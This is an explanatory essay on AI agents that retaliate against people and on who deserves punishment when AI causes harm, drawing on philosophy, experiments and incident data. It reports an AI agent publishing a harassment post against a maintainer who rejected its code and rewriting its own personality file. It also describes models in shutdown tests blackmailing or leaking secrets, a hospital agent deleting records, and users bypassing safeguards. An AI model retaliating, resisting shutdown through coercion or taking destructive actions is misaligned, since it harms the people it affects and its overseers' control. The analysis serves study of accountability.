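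He also released the file that described the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The only firm rules were not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. An agent that followed the file could easily take a rejection for bullying, although the file included no instruction to attack people who rejected the agent's work.

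If the operator is telling the truth, the agent chose its target, did the research, and wrote and published the post by itself. Shambaugh believes him. Shambaugh had earlier worked out from activity records that the agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour run, in which it was active day and night. The records are good evidence that the agent could work unattended, but weaker evidence that it made the attack without instruction, because a person could have sent one instruction during those 59 hours and the operator would have an obvious reason to deny it.

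The agent could also edit its own personality file, so it may have written some of the instructions it followed. The operator said he could not tell which model had added or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down".

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose exactly how much of the attack came from the agent and how much from its operator, because personalized harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is probably true for the next victim, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent another attack, because rewriting the personality file might stop an agent like this one but would not stop an operator who wanted the attack.

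### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

Shambaugh connects his case to tests that Anthropic ran in 2025. In invented scenarios, AI models that faced a shutdown tried to prevent it. Some threatened to reveal an affair, some leaked secrets, and some acted in ways that would have killed people. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

Suppose an executive plans to shut down an AI system, and the system emails him threatening to tell his wife about his affair unless he cancels. This is coercion. Punishment is a response to a wrong, but the threat would serve the same purpose whether or not the shutdown was unjust.

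The system isn't punishing the executive for the affair either, since it offers to keep his secret if he gives in. Whether it exposes him depends on whether he complies, not on what he deserves.

The threat also comes before the injury, which is too early for retaliation. If the system exposed the affair once the shutdown was certain, when the threat could no longer help it, that would look much more like payback. Even then, the system could have a strategic reason, because carrying out the threat against one executive would make a threat more effective against the next.

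The executive would be safer if the system had no access to his private messages, or could not send emails without approval. An apology or a better explanation would do little to protect him, because the system hasn't misunderstood him.

MJ Rathbun's attack was partly retaliation, because the agent complained of a wrong that it said had already happened and published without making a threat first. But Shambaugh thinks the agent was also trying to shame him into accepting its code. That aim is close to MacLachlan's description of revenge as forcible persuasion.

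### Imitation, strategy or grievance

A language model might retaliate because it has learned how people write in such situations, because retaliating helps it reach a goal, or because it has something like a grievance. More than one of these could be true.

ChatGPT's part in the parking disputes looks like imitation, since it had nothing to gain or resent. Researchers can test for imitation by changing the wording of a situation while keeping the stakes the same. If a model retaliates when its instructions describe it as a proud genius, but not when they describe it as a patient assistant, the description explains much of the retaliation.

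Some models respond to changes in what retaliation can achieve, as a strategic player should. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and in 2% when the chance was 75%. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro (2025) cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, when nobody could punish it afterward. It explained its moves in terms of trust and reputation until the last round, and then in terms of strategy and defection.

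The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether a player holds a grievance. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so a resentful player and a selfish one would both defect after a betrayal and in the last round.

A better test would make revenge possible only at a loss to the model and with no strategic benefit. After the final round, for instance, a model could be allowed to give up one of its own points to take three from the player who had betrayed it. They would never meet again, and no one else would find out, so a purely strategic player would keep the point. If the model gave up the point to hurt a player who had betrayed it on purpose, but not one who had defected by accident or done nothing, its behavior would at least resemble that of someone with a grievance.

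People also accept a loss to punish those who break social norms, as Affonso notes, and models learn from what people write. A model that gave up the point to punish might therefore still be imitating us. Repeating the test with unfamiliar wording would help show whether it was, since a copied habit should depend more on whether the situation resembles a familiar story.

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. Das and Dube used a technique that estimates which words this activity is preparing the model to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, they found signs of the word "exploit" 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before it appeared in the model's written reasoning. They also removed individual sentences from the reasoning to see which ones affected what came later. Researchers could use such methods to test whether the memory of a betrayal is driving a decision even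 when the model gives another reason. This would not show that the model resents the betrayal, because it is possible to think about exploitation without feeling resentment, as a novelist might when planning a revenge scene.

The most likely explanation for MJ Rathbun's post seems to be imitation shaped by a combative personality file, with some strategy mixed in. The post resembles many complaints about gatekeeping that people have written online, and the file encouraged that tone. Someone with the agent's files and models could test this explanation by rejecting its code many times under different conditions. If removing the file's line about not standing down stopped the attacks, the instructions would be the main cause. If the attacks stopped when a public post could not change the decision, that would point to strategy. If the agent kept attacking Shambaugh after he accepted the code,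 a grievance would become more plausible.

Even a grievance might be easier to deal with in such an agent than in a person. According to its file, the agent starts each session fresh and its files are its memory. A grudge that lasted between sessions would probably have to be written in those files, where the operator could read and delete it.

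## Who, if anyone, deserves punishment when an AI system causes harm?

When an AI system causes harm, the people most likely to deserve punishment are those who knew it was dangerous and released or used it anyway. The system itself probably can't deserve punishment, at least today. In some cases nobody deserves punishment, because everyone involved took reasonable care.

### What it takes to deserve punishment

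Culpability depends on intention, knowledge and control. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher sets a fairly strict standard for it. He thinks people deserve retributive blame for a harm only if they intended it, were recklessly indifferent to it, or were grossly negligent. Punishment must also be a hardship for the recipient, who must be able to understand it as condemnation.

The hospital's agent caused the harm by deleting the records, and nobody was directing it at the time. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) assumes that many existing systems are agents in a minimal sense, because they represent the world, have goals and act on both. But toddlers and many animals are also agents in this sense, and it is far from obvious that they can be blameworthy.

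Altehenger and Menges also doubt that blame could harm an AI system. To do so, blame would have to cause the system pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. They think present systems probably feel nothing, and they see little reason to assume that an AI system wants to avoid blame, as most people do. They argue that blaming a system can still make sense for other reasons, such as changing how it behaves. That would be a reason to correct the system, but it would not show that the system deserved to suffer.

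An engineer at the vendor who skipped the test to save time, knowing what the agent might do without it, may well have been reckless. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes recklessness as acting despite being aware of a substantial and unjustified risk. The engineer need not have foreseen that the agent would delete appointment records, as long as she knew that it might delete files people needed. A colleague who wrote a different part of the code and did not know that anyone had skipped the test would deserve no punishment.

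A company can also be culpable. Abbott and Sarch give the example of a manufacturer that learns from its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and carries on. In their view, this shows too little regard for the people who drink the water. The vendor would be similarly culpable if its engineers had reported earlier deletions and its managers had released the agent unchanged. The hospital, which deployed the agent, would share the fault if it had seen those reports and still let the agent delete records without a backup. It would be much less culpable if the vendor had assured it that the agent was safe.

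Unlike the employee, who made an innocent mistake, a user who tricked the agent into ignoring its safeguards would be at fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass such safeguards. It also proposes strict liability for users who take commonly known risks, which is harder to defend as punishment because a court could convict someone who had honestly and reasonably misunderstood what the agent would do.

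### The retribution gap

People may go on looking for someone to punish even when nobody meets these conditions. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap, and argues for it in six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people try to blame that agent or someone responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots do more, they will probably cause more such outcomes.
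3. People will therefore try to blame the robots, or those who made them.
4. But neither the robots nor their makers will be appropriate targets.
5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and no such person exists, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines this as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign to anyone and how much we intuitively think someone should bear.

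In 2007 Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that it could choose the wrong targets, or to blame the commander, who did not decide whom it attacked. Punishing the machine, he thought, would make no sense unless it could suffer. He concluded that using such weapons is unjust, because we owe it to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths.

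Danaher isn't objecting to autonomous machines, and he is more interested in everyday ones, such as self-driving cars. He also separates punishment from compensation, which he thinks is easier to arrange. An insurance fund could pay the 400 patients even if nobody was at fault, but it would not satisfy a patient who wanted someone to suffer for what happened.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Danaher argues that the makers will often be the wrong targets, for two reasons. A machine that learns may do things they neither intended nor expected, and large teams build these machines, so each member bears at most a small share of the blame. He accepts that it will sometimes be right to punish makers, and claims only that this will become more difficult as machines act more independently. Some writers reject even this kind of claim. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*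 (2025), for example, argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap.

A strict retributivist could also object to the fifth step, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher agrees about desert, but he worries about what people will do with a desire to punish that nothing can properly satisfy. They may pick a scapegoat, or they may lose respect for courts that never find anyone guilty, and take the law into their own hands.

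He also sees an opportunity for people who want to replace retribution with something else. *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Canato, 2025) starts from the responsibility gap and argues for replacing traditional punishment with restorative approaches.

One way to close the gap would be to make senior managers answer for whatever their company's machines do, as military commanders can answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but could be unjust. He cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. Announcing such a rule in advance would give managers fair warning, but a manager who had taken every reasonable precaution would still not be culpable.

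*Closing the Responsibility Gap* suggests giving responsibility mainly to people who had "prerequisite control" and expected to benefit personally. That seems a sensible way to decide who should pay the patients. As a rule for punishment, it has the same weakness, because expecting to benefit from a product is not a fault.

### No one at fault, or many people slightly at fault

Danaher gives two reasons for doubting that makers deserve blame and treats both as sources of the retribution gap, but only the first leaves retributive justice with nobody to punish. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated what a machine did, nobody is culpable. If a large team built it carelessly, many people are culpable and each may deserve a little punishment.

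Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert programmers who each write part of the software for a self-driving car. Neither part is faulty, but the two interact in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts driving into people who wear striped shirts. The deaths would be terrible, but neither programmer would deserve punishment.

Suppose instead that twenty engineers at the hospital's vendor each ignored one small warning, so each deserves only a reprimand. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also predicts that investigators will rarely find a single culprit when many agents are involved. It compares this to assigning responsibility within a corporation, and adds that evidence of negligent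 operating policies could shift the blame.

The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because courts already punish corporations. In 2012 the oil company BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and to pay more than $4 billion. A company can also be more culpable than any of its junior staff if its managers arranged the work so that nobody saw the whole danger. Abbott and Sarch describe the legal doctrine of collective knowledge, which lets courts treat an organization as if it knew facts that it culpably kept itself from learning.

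Punishing companies has drawbacks too. A fine takes money from shareholders who may have done nothing wrong, and it may not satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted courts to punish individual bankers as well as their banks.

Abbott and Sarch think it would be a mistake to trace every harm back to individuals. Prosecutors would have to treat momentary lapses of attention as crimes and search people's working lives for them. So even a good legal system will leave unpunished some small faults that together did great damage.

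In some cases someone is clearly culpable, but nobody can identify them or prove what they knew. The anonymous author of a computer virus deserves punishment whether or not the police find him. If prosecutors can't show that a vendor's managers knew a test was skipped, they lack evidence, and a new theory of responsibility would not help much. Requiring vendors to record which tests they skip, and who approved skipping them, would probably help more.

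### Should people distrust the wish to punish?

A more radical reply to Danaher is that people should not trust the desire for retribution that creates the gap. According to this debunking argument, anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterring others. Angry people feel that a wrongdoer should suffer whether or not any good comes of it. But the anger would have been just as useful to our ancestors if nobody deserved to suffer, so the feeling is poor evidence that anyone does.

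Defenders of this reply think people can learn to control the feeling, as they can learn to control an unconscious prejudice. Someone might practice the rule "If a machine harms somebody and I can't find anyone to blame, I will remind myself that retribution is the wrong response."

If the argument works, it weakens thought experiments that rely on this kind of feeling, such as the one about the rapist on a tropical island. But it may also undermine the feeling that it is wrong to punish an innocent person, even to prevent other harm, because that feeling may have evolved for its usefulness too. Anyone who dismisses the first feeling because of its origins needs another reason to keep the second, which protects people like the hospital employee.

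The debunking argument also adds little in the cases for which its defenders recommend it, because retributive justice already forbids punishment if nobody was culpable. And the rule about machines could do harm in other cases, because failing to find a culpable person doesn't show that there isn't one. For example, a vendor that had destroyed its test records would benefit if the public stopped looking for a culprit.

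### The case for punishing machines

Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, imagines a gardening robot that has learned to break windows instead of pruning bushes. Nobody can explain why, no other robot of its kind does this, and its makers could not reasonably have foreseen it. She thinks it is most accurate to say that the robot itself caused the damage, which makes being angry with it as reasonable as being angry with a dog that bites the mailman.

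Mulligan's case for punishing a robot doesn't depend on whether it is culpable. A robot as blameworthy as a person deserves a penalty, while one that is more like a rock deserves neither good treatment nor bad, so its moral status gives us no reason to spare it. She argues for punishing the robot to give the victim satisfaction, by which she means restoring the victim's standing after the injury. A court could have the owner hand the robot over to the victim, as early medieval law did with animals and objects that had caused death or serious damage. The victim could then keep it, or take it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat.

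This is supervised revenge, as the title of Mulligan's article suggests, so it does not establish who deserves punishment. It may not work, either. She cites research suggesting that revenge satisfies people when the offender recognizes why he is suffering, but can also keep them upset by making them think about him for longer. Since a robot may be unable to show such recognition, she suggests that an authority or the public acknowledge the wrong instead. Revenge is even harder with software, because deleting one hospital's copy of an agent that still runs in 1,000 others would probably give the patients little satisfaction.

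In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that future military robots would deserve blame for acting wrongly if they could weigh moral considerations and respond to criticism. When blamed, such a robot would enter a state he calls "machine guilt", in which it would register that it had acted wrongly and how seriously, then revise how it judged similar actions. It would not have to feel anything. Cogley's reason is that blame serves to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, and both would be possible with such a robot.

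Cogley is also answering Sparrow, who held that we can punish a machine only if it can suffer. In Sparrow's view, its suffering would have to matter enough that we would feel we had done something terrible if it turned out to be innocent. But sending such a machine to war would endanger a being that matters morally, which defeats the purpose of using machines to spare human soldiers. Cogley concedes that treatment which harms nobody may not strictly count as punishment, so he writes "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. He thinks this could educate, deter and restore trust as human punishment does, with less moral harm.

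Cogley asks why engineers would not simply build the robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. He accepts that they might, which is a large concession, because nobody would then need to punish it. His robot comes closer to answering for its conduct than a window-breaking gardener does, but he defends mostly correction, with public condemnation added. That would not satisfy someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve hardship.

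Abbott and Sarch take the idea of punishing AI systems seriously but reject it. They describe an art project in which a program, Random Darknet Shopper, received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police took the program into custody along with its purchases. That example is fairly simple, because the police could have gone after the people who supplied the money and put the drugs on display. The argument for punishing an AI system is strongest for what they call a "Hard AI Crime", in which the law cannot reasonably trace what the system did to any culpable person.

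A conviction might do some good in such a case. The system's developers and owners would lose money if a court had it destroyed, so they would have a reason to take more care, even though the threat of punishment wouldn't frighten the system itself. A conviction could also publicly affirm that the victims were wronged. Abbott and Sarch sketch how a court might decide that a self-driving car intended to hit a pedestrian. Experts would testify about whether the car had looked for ways to make a collision more likely and adjusted its driving accordingly.

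However, punishing AI systems could have considerable drawbacks. Convicting things that may have no mind could make criminal condemnation mean less. It could also suggest that AI systems are on a par with people, and so encourage claims that they have rights. The penalty could harm innocent people who own or rely on the system. Abbott and Sarch conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption. This seems right, because making the vendor pay would deter it at least as well as destroying its agent, and a court can say that the patients suffered a wrong without convicting a program.

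### Scapegoats

Punishing a machine can also help the people behind it escape blame. Danaher describes studies in which people blamed a robot more when it had more autonomy, when it looked more human, and when it explained less about what it was doing. A company that wanted to avoid blame would therefore have a reason to give its machines human features and keep their workings obscure.

An experiment that Cogley cites shows how easily this could happen, although he uses it to argue that people would accept punishing robots. Participants played a game in which they had to find seven items. They all found at least seven, but a robot named Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterward, 65% held Robovie at least partly accountable, and 71% thought it was acting on its own, when hidden experimenters were controlling it.

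If a court deleted the hospital's agent, the vendor could announce that justice had been done, install a new version and skip the next test as well. Cogley says that programmers and commanders who acted wrongly should still face punishment, so in principle both they and the machine could be punished. In practice, investigators have limited time and may stop once they can convict the machine.

A person with little control can also become the scapegoat. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and charged the safety driver instead. The paper warns that liability may fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. The driver may have been at fault, since her job was to take over when necessary. But her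 guilt or innocence would not settle whether Uber had taken enough care in designing and supervising its tests.

After Herzberg's death, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tires. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with the crash. The attackers may have had other motives, but if they wanted revenge for Herzberg, they targeted none of the people or companies that might have been at fault.

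### Would more capable agents change the answer?

Danaher's doubts about machines rested partly on the AI of the time. He pointed to chess programs, which work very differently from human minds, and thought that even a more humanlike machine might be insensitive to moral reasons. Today's language models can explain why an act was wrong, and the agent MJ Rathbun published an apology for its attack on Scott Shambaugh. Being able to explain and apologize brings a system closer to answering for what it did, although it may only be imitating what people say.

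Being able to do longer and harder tasks doesn't by itself make an AI system more culpable. An agent might run a hospital's entire records department and still treat the patients' welfare as just another instruction to follow. Better evidence of culpability would be that the agent understood what its actions would do to the patients, could have held back for their sake, and went ahead for a goal of its own.

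A court would also have to identify the right agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* rejects criminal responsibility for AI agents partly because it is difficult to give them traceable identities. If the vendor had made 1,000 copies of the hospital's agent and had since retrained the original, it would be unclear which of these programs, if any, deserved punishment for the deletion.

If a future AI system could suffer, punishment would matter to it, and so would whether the punishment was deserved. Abbott and Sarch think that convicting an AI system without proof of fault would not wrong it, because present systems have no feelings or interests, but they say this would change if it had them. Mulligan's comparison with a rock would also no longer hold. A court would need to establish the system's guilt as carefully as a person's.

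As AI agents become more capable, the people behind them might also become more culpable. Danaher expects the retribution gap to grow because makers are less able to predict each action as agents act more independently. But makers learn from experience that agents do unexpected things. Once a vendor knows this, it can be reckless to release without safeguards an agent that can delete patient records, even if nobody could have predicted which records it would delete.

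Danaher thinks it would be unfair to treat building any highly autonomous machine as reckless, especially a useful one. He is right that not every accident is evidence of recklessness. A vendor might test its agent thoroughly, limit what it could delete and keep backups, and the agent might still harm patients in a way nobody had thought of. The vendor would not deserve punishment for that harm.

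## What do people harmed by AI want, and what do they get?

In experiments, many people want to punish an AI system that has done serious harm, although they doubt this would achieve much. They also want to punish the people and companies behind it. In practice, victims rarely see either punishment or repair. Companies usually issue a statement, and victims received money in about 6% of the 1,060 incidents that one research team examined.

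The main experiments asked people about invented cases, so they are better evidence of what onlookers want than of what victims want. For example, a patient whose cancer appointment disappeared might care most about rebooking it.

### Wanting to punish a machine

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 people in the United States a short description of an offence in medicine or war. The offender was a human, an AI program or a robot, and either had a human supervisor or acted autonomously. Each participant read one version and rated the offender on a scale from 0 to 3. These were the averages:

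| | Human | AI program or robot |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible it was | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| How much to punish it | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| How aware it was of what it did | 1.92 | 0.54 |

Participants wanted to punish machines that they thought were barely aware of their actions. Those who read about a machine had already rated whether punishing one would work, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average they doubted that it would deter the machine (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), but leaned toward thinking it could reform the machine (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay a fine. A smaller study of 244 people, chosen to match the country's population, had similar results.

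Lima and colleagues suggest that people who ask to punish a machine may mostly want it reformed. If so, many of them might accept a repair instead. However, participants who had more faith in reform did not want more punishment (correlation −0.02), while those who had more faith in deterrence did (0.34). Participants also varied a good deal around the average, and a significant number wanted no punishment for the machine at all.

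People outside the United States also want to blame machines. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany a version of Robert Sparrow's example, in which an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. A General Smith had sent the plane to attack a factory. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system called EMEX2 for others.

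Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but on average still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. In Japan the rating was not clearly different from the midpoint. The difference in responsibility ratings between the two pilots was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany.

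Participants in all three countries also held the general more responsible when he sent the AI system than when he sent a human pilot. The average for pilot and general together hardly changed, so people seem to have moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but the general's ratings suggest the opposite, although he still received less blame than a human pilot would have.

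These results only partly support Danaher's prediction of a retribution gap, because Kneer and Christen asked about moral responsibility, not punishment. Someone could hold the general responsible but want him only to explain himself or resign.

Punishing a machine may also satisfy people less than punishing a human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam (2026) found that people were less satisfied that justice had prevailed when the wrongdoer they punished was a machine. Their follow-up experiments reproduced only some of these findings. Punishment may be meant to communicate something to wrongdoers or to make them suffer, and a machine seems a poor target for either purpose. Eng and Yam tested both as possible explanations.

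In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn that the law's response to AI harm may leave victims and the public dissatisfied, whether it punishes the system or a human in its place. They call this a "satisfaction gap" and point out that little is known about which punishments people would accept. Deleting a program might not seem like a punishment, since people do not see switching a machine off as harmful in itself. In one experiment they cite, participants hesitated to switch off a robot only if it objected and said it was afraid of the dark.

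What people say about punishing machines may also differ from what they do. Ungless and colleagues describe a study by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program split money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own money so that the computer would get less, then acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. A victim's first reaction may therefore be a bad guide to what would satisfy her a month later.

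Researchers also need to find out whether results about robots apply to software without a body, and whether blaming an AI system makes people blame its makers less. In Lima and colleagues' experiment, participants wanted to punish manufacturers and supervisors too, which suggests that people don't necessarily put all the blame on the machine. But neither Lima and colleagues nor Kneer and Christen asked people to choose between punishment and repair. Researchers could ask real victims to choose among money, an explanation, a safer system and a penalty for the company.

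### What blame can reveal

In 2023 the families of patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth. They alleged that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to refuse care that doctors had approved. According to the lawsuit, the company knew that 90% of the refusals were wrong and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision, using the algorithm only as a guide.

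Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, use this case to argue that institutions should study the public's blame instead of dismissing it as irrational. They think an AI system cannot be responsible for anything, because it has no moral understanding and cannot make repairs. But people who blame one may still be noticing a real failure. Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint, which patients and staff at the hospital with the deleted records might express like this:

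- **Ignorance.** A patient says, "I have no idea why my appointment vanished." This suggests that the system is too opaque, and that someone should explain it.
- **Diminished control.** A clerk says, "I saw it deleting files and couldn't stop it." This suggests that people had too little power to intervene.
- **Condemnation.** A relative says, "Nobody should let a machine do that to sick people." This suggests that the system crossed a moral boundary, and that a technical repair may not be enough.

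The idea is sensible, but Killoran and Park do not test whether the kind of complaint people make reliably matches the failure investigators later find. A patient baffled by the deletion may be right that nobody explained the agent to her, even though the main cause was the test the vendor skipped. Doctors have the same difficulty with pain. It is a good reason to examine a patient, but it isn't always felt where the injury is.

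Complaints can also be missing where the harm is worst. If fewer than 1% of patients appeal refusals, an insurer that counts complaints might conclude that its algorithm works well. Someone would have to check a sample of the unchallenged refusals to find out whether it does.

### What happens after an incident

*What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the responses to 1,060 incidents by four aims. The incidents come from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers maintain. An incident could involve several kinds of response, or none.

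| Aim | Share of incidents | Responses included |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging harm | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attributing responsibility | 47% | Investigations (34%), lawsuits or other legal action (17%) |
| Providing remedies | 15% | Fines, bans, dismissals and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Changing systems | 28% | Removing content or recalling products (11%), redesign (11%), new laws or policies (7%), discontinuing a product (4%) |

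The first row, "Acknowledging harm", also counts denials and excuses. For example, when Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash, it published data from the car to suggest that the driver was at fault. The share of companies that admitted doing harm must therefore be lower than 51%, perhaps much lower.

Xiao and colleagues also classify recalls and removed content inconsistently, as changes to systems in their table and as remedies in their text. The 28% of incidents that led to changes must include them, because the other three responses in that row total at most 22%. Counting them as remedies instead would reduce the share of incidents that led to changes to at most 22% and could raise the share with remedies to about 26%.

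The data have other limits. The repository relies heavily on news reports, so it probably includes too many famous cases and misses private settlements and quiet repairs. Some lawsuits were still going on. GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model, classified most of the incidents and agreed with human coders 87% of the time about which responses had occurred. Errors at that rate matter most for rare responses such as compensation. In some incidents no company owed anyone money, so the 6% does not mean that 94% of victims went unpaid.

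Even so, the gap between making statements and repairing harm is probably too large for these errors to explain. Companies that made AI systems issued statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53. The sums varied widely. DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over misleading tipping practices, while a court in Milan ordered Google to pay a businessman €3,800 because its search suggestions had damaged his reputation.

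The repository records penalties in 114 incidents and compensation in 65. Regulators imposed nearly all the penalties, and fines generally go to the regulator, not to the people harmed. Both penalties and compensation are rare, and most incidents have neither on record, so the figures give little support to the idea that punishment is crowding out repair.

### How a restorative process could run

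Canato proposes applying restorative justice to harm from AI by bringing together victims, developers, the organizations that use AI systems, and regulators. Victims might receive an explanation of the error, a promise to correct it, and commitments to wider reform. She cites six principles from Britain's Restorative Justice Council, including a neutral process, the safety of everyone taking part, and voluntary participation.

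After the deletion of the hospital's records, the process might go like this:

1. A facilitator who works for neither the hospital nor the vendor asks the patients what happened to them and whether they want to take part. Since there are 400 of them, some may choose others to speak for them.
2. The hospital and the vendor explain what they did, including who decided to skip the test, and hand over the agent's activity records.
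3. The patients describe what the missed care did to them and ask questions.
4. Everyone tries to agree on repairs, such as urgent appointments, payment for those who became sicker, and a backup that the agent cannot delete.
5. The facilitator checks six months later whether the hospital and the vendor have kept their promises.

Nobody in Canato's list of participants speaks for the AI system, and two people would probably have to. A senior manager at the vendor could accept obligations on the system's behalf, because she can order changes and spend money. An independent engineer could explain the activity records, since the vendor's own engineers would have a reason to leave out embarrassing details. The patients could also question the system. It might give a plausible but false account of its reasons, so the engineer would need to check its answers against the records.

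If an AI system ever had interests of its own, someone might need to defend those as well. The vendor would be a poor choice, because it could save money by blaming the system.

A restorative process has some advantages over a trial in a case like this. It can begin before anyone has proved who was culpable, it can deal with twenty small faults at once, and it gives the patients a say in what happens. Xiao and colleagues found that the people affected rarely had a say, even when companies paid.

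But the vendor could refuse to come, or it could bring lawyers, offer sick patients a small sum, and ask for their silence. If its managers knew the agent was dangerous, some patients may reasonably want a public finding of guilt, which a private agreement would not give them. A patient should be able to decline the process without losing the right to sue.

Canato would put pressure on companies by making them strictly liable, outside the criminal law, for breaking safety standards, even if nobody could show that the breach directly caused the harm. A modest safety penalty can be imposed fairly without that proof, just as an inspector may fine a restaurant before anyone falls ill. Using the same rule to compensate victims would be harder to justify, because a company could have to pay for an injury it had no part in.

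### What an apology can do

A company's apology can establish that the harm happened and that the victim did not cause it. It can also explain the error and commit the company to change. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline acknowledged the mistake and promised to update the system. But Ungless and colleagues cite the same case as an example of the airline trying to shift responsibility onto an algorithm. The customer won his case because the airline was responsible for what its chatbot told him, just as it was for the contents of its website.

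An apology is therefore most useful when it contains something others can check. The hospital's vendor could write, "We skipped the deletion test on 3 May, we will pay for your treatment, and an outside engineer will test the next version." This tells the patients what the vendor did wrong and commits it to payment and an outside test, whereas "We are sorry for any inconvenience" commits it to nothing. The specific apology may also give the patients evidence for a lawsuit, so the vendor's lawyers may advise against it.

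A machine's apology can help in small matters. Ungless and colleagues suggest that when an AI system frustrates someone, an effective attempt at repair can reduce that person's desire to punish. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, for example, the user mostly needs it to admit the mistake and give the right ones.

In the case of the deleted records, the agent could report accurately what it had done and restore any files it could find. It couldn't pay the patients, and it could keep a promise to behave differently only if the vendor left the necessary changes in place. If the vendor let the agent apologize but said nothing itself, the patients would get an apology from the one participant that couldn't repair most of the damage.

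### Repair before pain

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an injured person should look for ways to repair the harm and prevent more of it, not for ways to hurt the person responsible. Making that person pay for the repair gives him a reason to be careful, and though the payment may hurt him, that isn't its purpose.

The post distinguishes restitution, which applies when someone has gained at another's expense, from damages, which apply when someone has caused a loss. Suppose the vendor saved $50,000 by skipping the test and the patients lost $200,000. Restitution of the vendor's gain would leave the patients $150,000 short, so they need damages.

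Its author would even let people impose some losses on others without asking, if they reverse the losses and share the profit fairly. Someone who could gain $100,000 by costing another person $20,000 might repay the $20,000 and split the remaining $80,000 equally, leaving the other person $40,000 better off. This applies only to losses that money can reverse. If a rocket lands on a car, the car's owner can buy another. If it lands on a unique work of art, the rocket company still owes compensation but cannot undo the loss. The same is true of the hospital if a patient dies because it lost her appointment.

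The proposal handles honest mistakes better than retaliation does, because it requires nothing beyond paying for the repair. Even that cost could ruin the employee who gave the ambiguous instruction, so the author recommends wider liability insurance, like the insurance drivers must carry. Deliberate wrongs are harder to handle. A rich saboteur could delete the records, pay for the repair and do it again, and a retributivist would say he deserves punishment as well.

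### When most harms go undetected

A commenter on *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* objected that making thieves return what they took will not deter theft if they are rarely caught.

The same applies to a vendor that skips a test. Suppose that skipping it saves the vendor 30 and causes harm of 100, and that people trace the harm to the vendor one time in ten. If the vendor then pays for the harm, its average payment is:

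100 × 1/10 = 10

It comes out 20 ahead by skipping the test. For the average payment to equal the harm, the vendor must pay ten times as much when someone does catch it:

1,000 × 1/10 = 100

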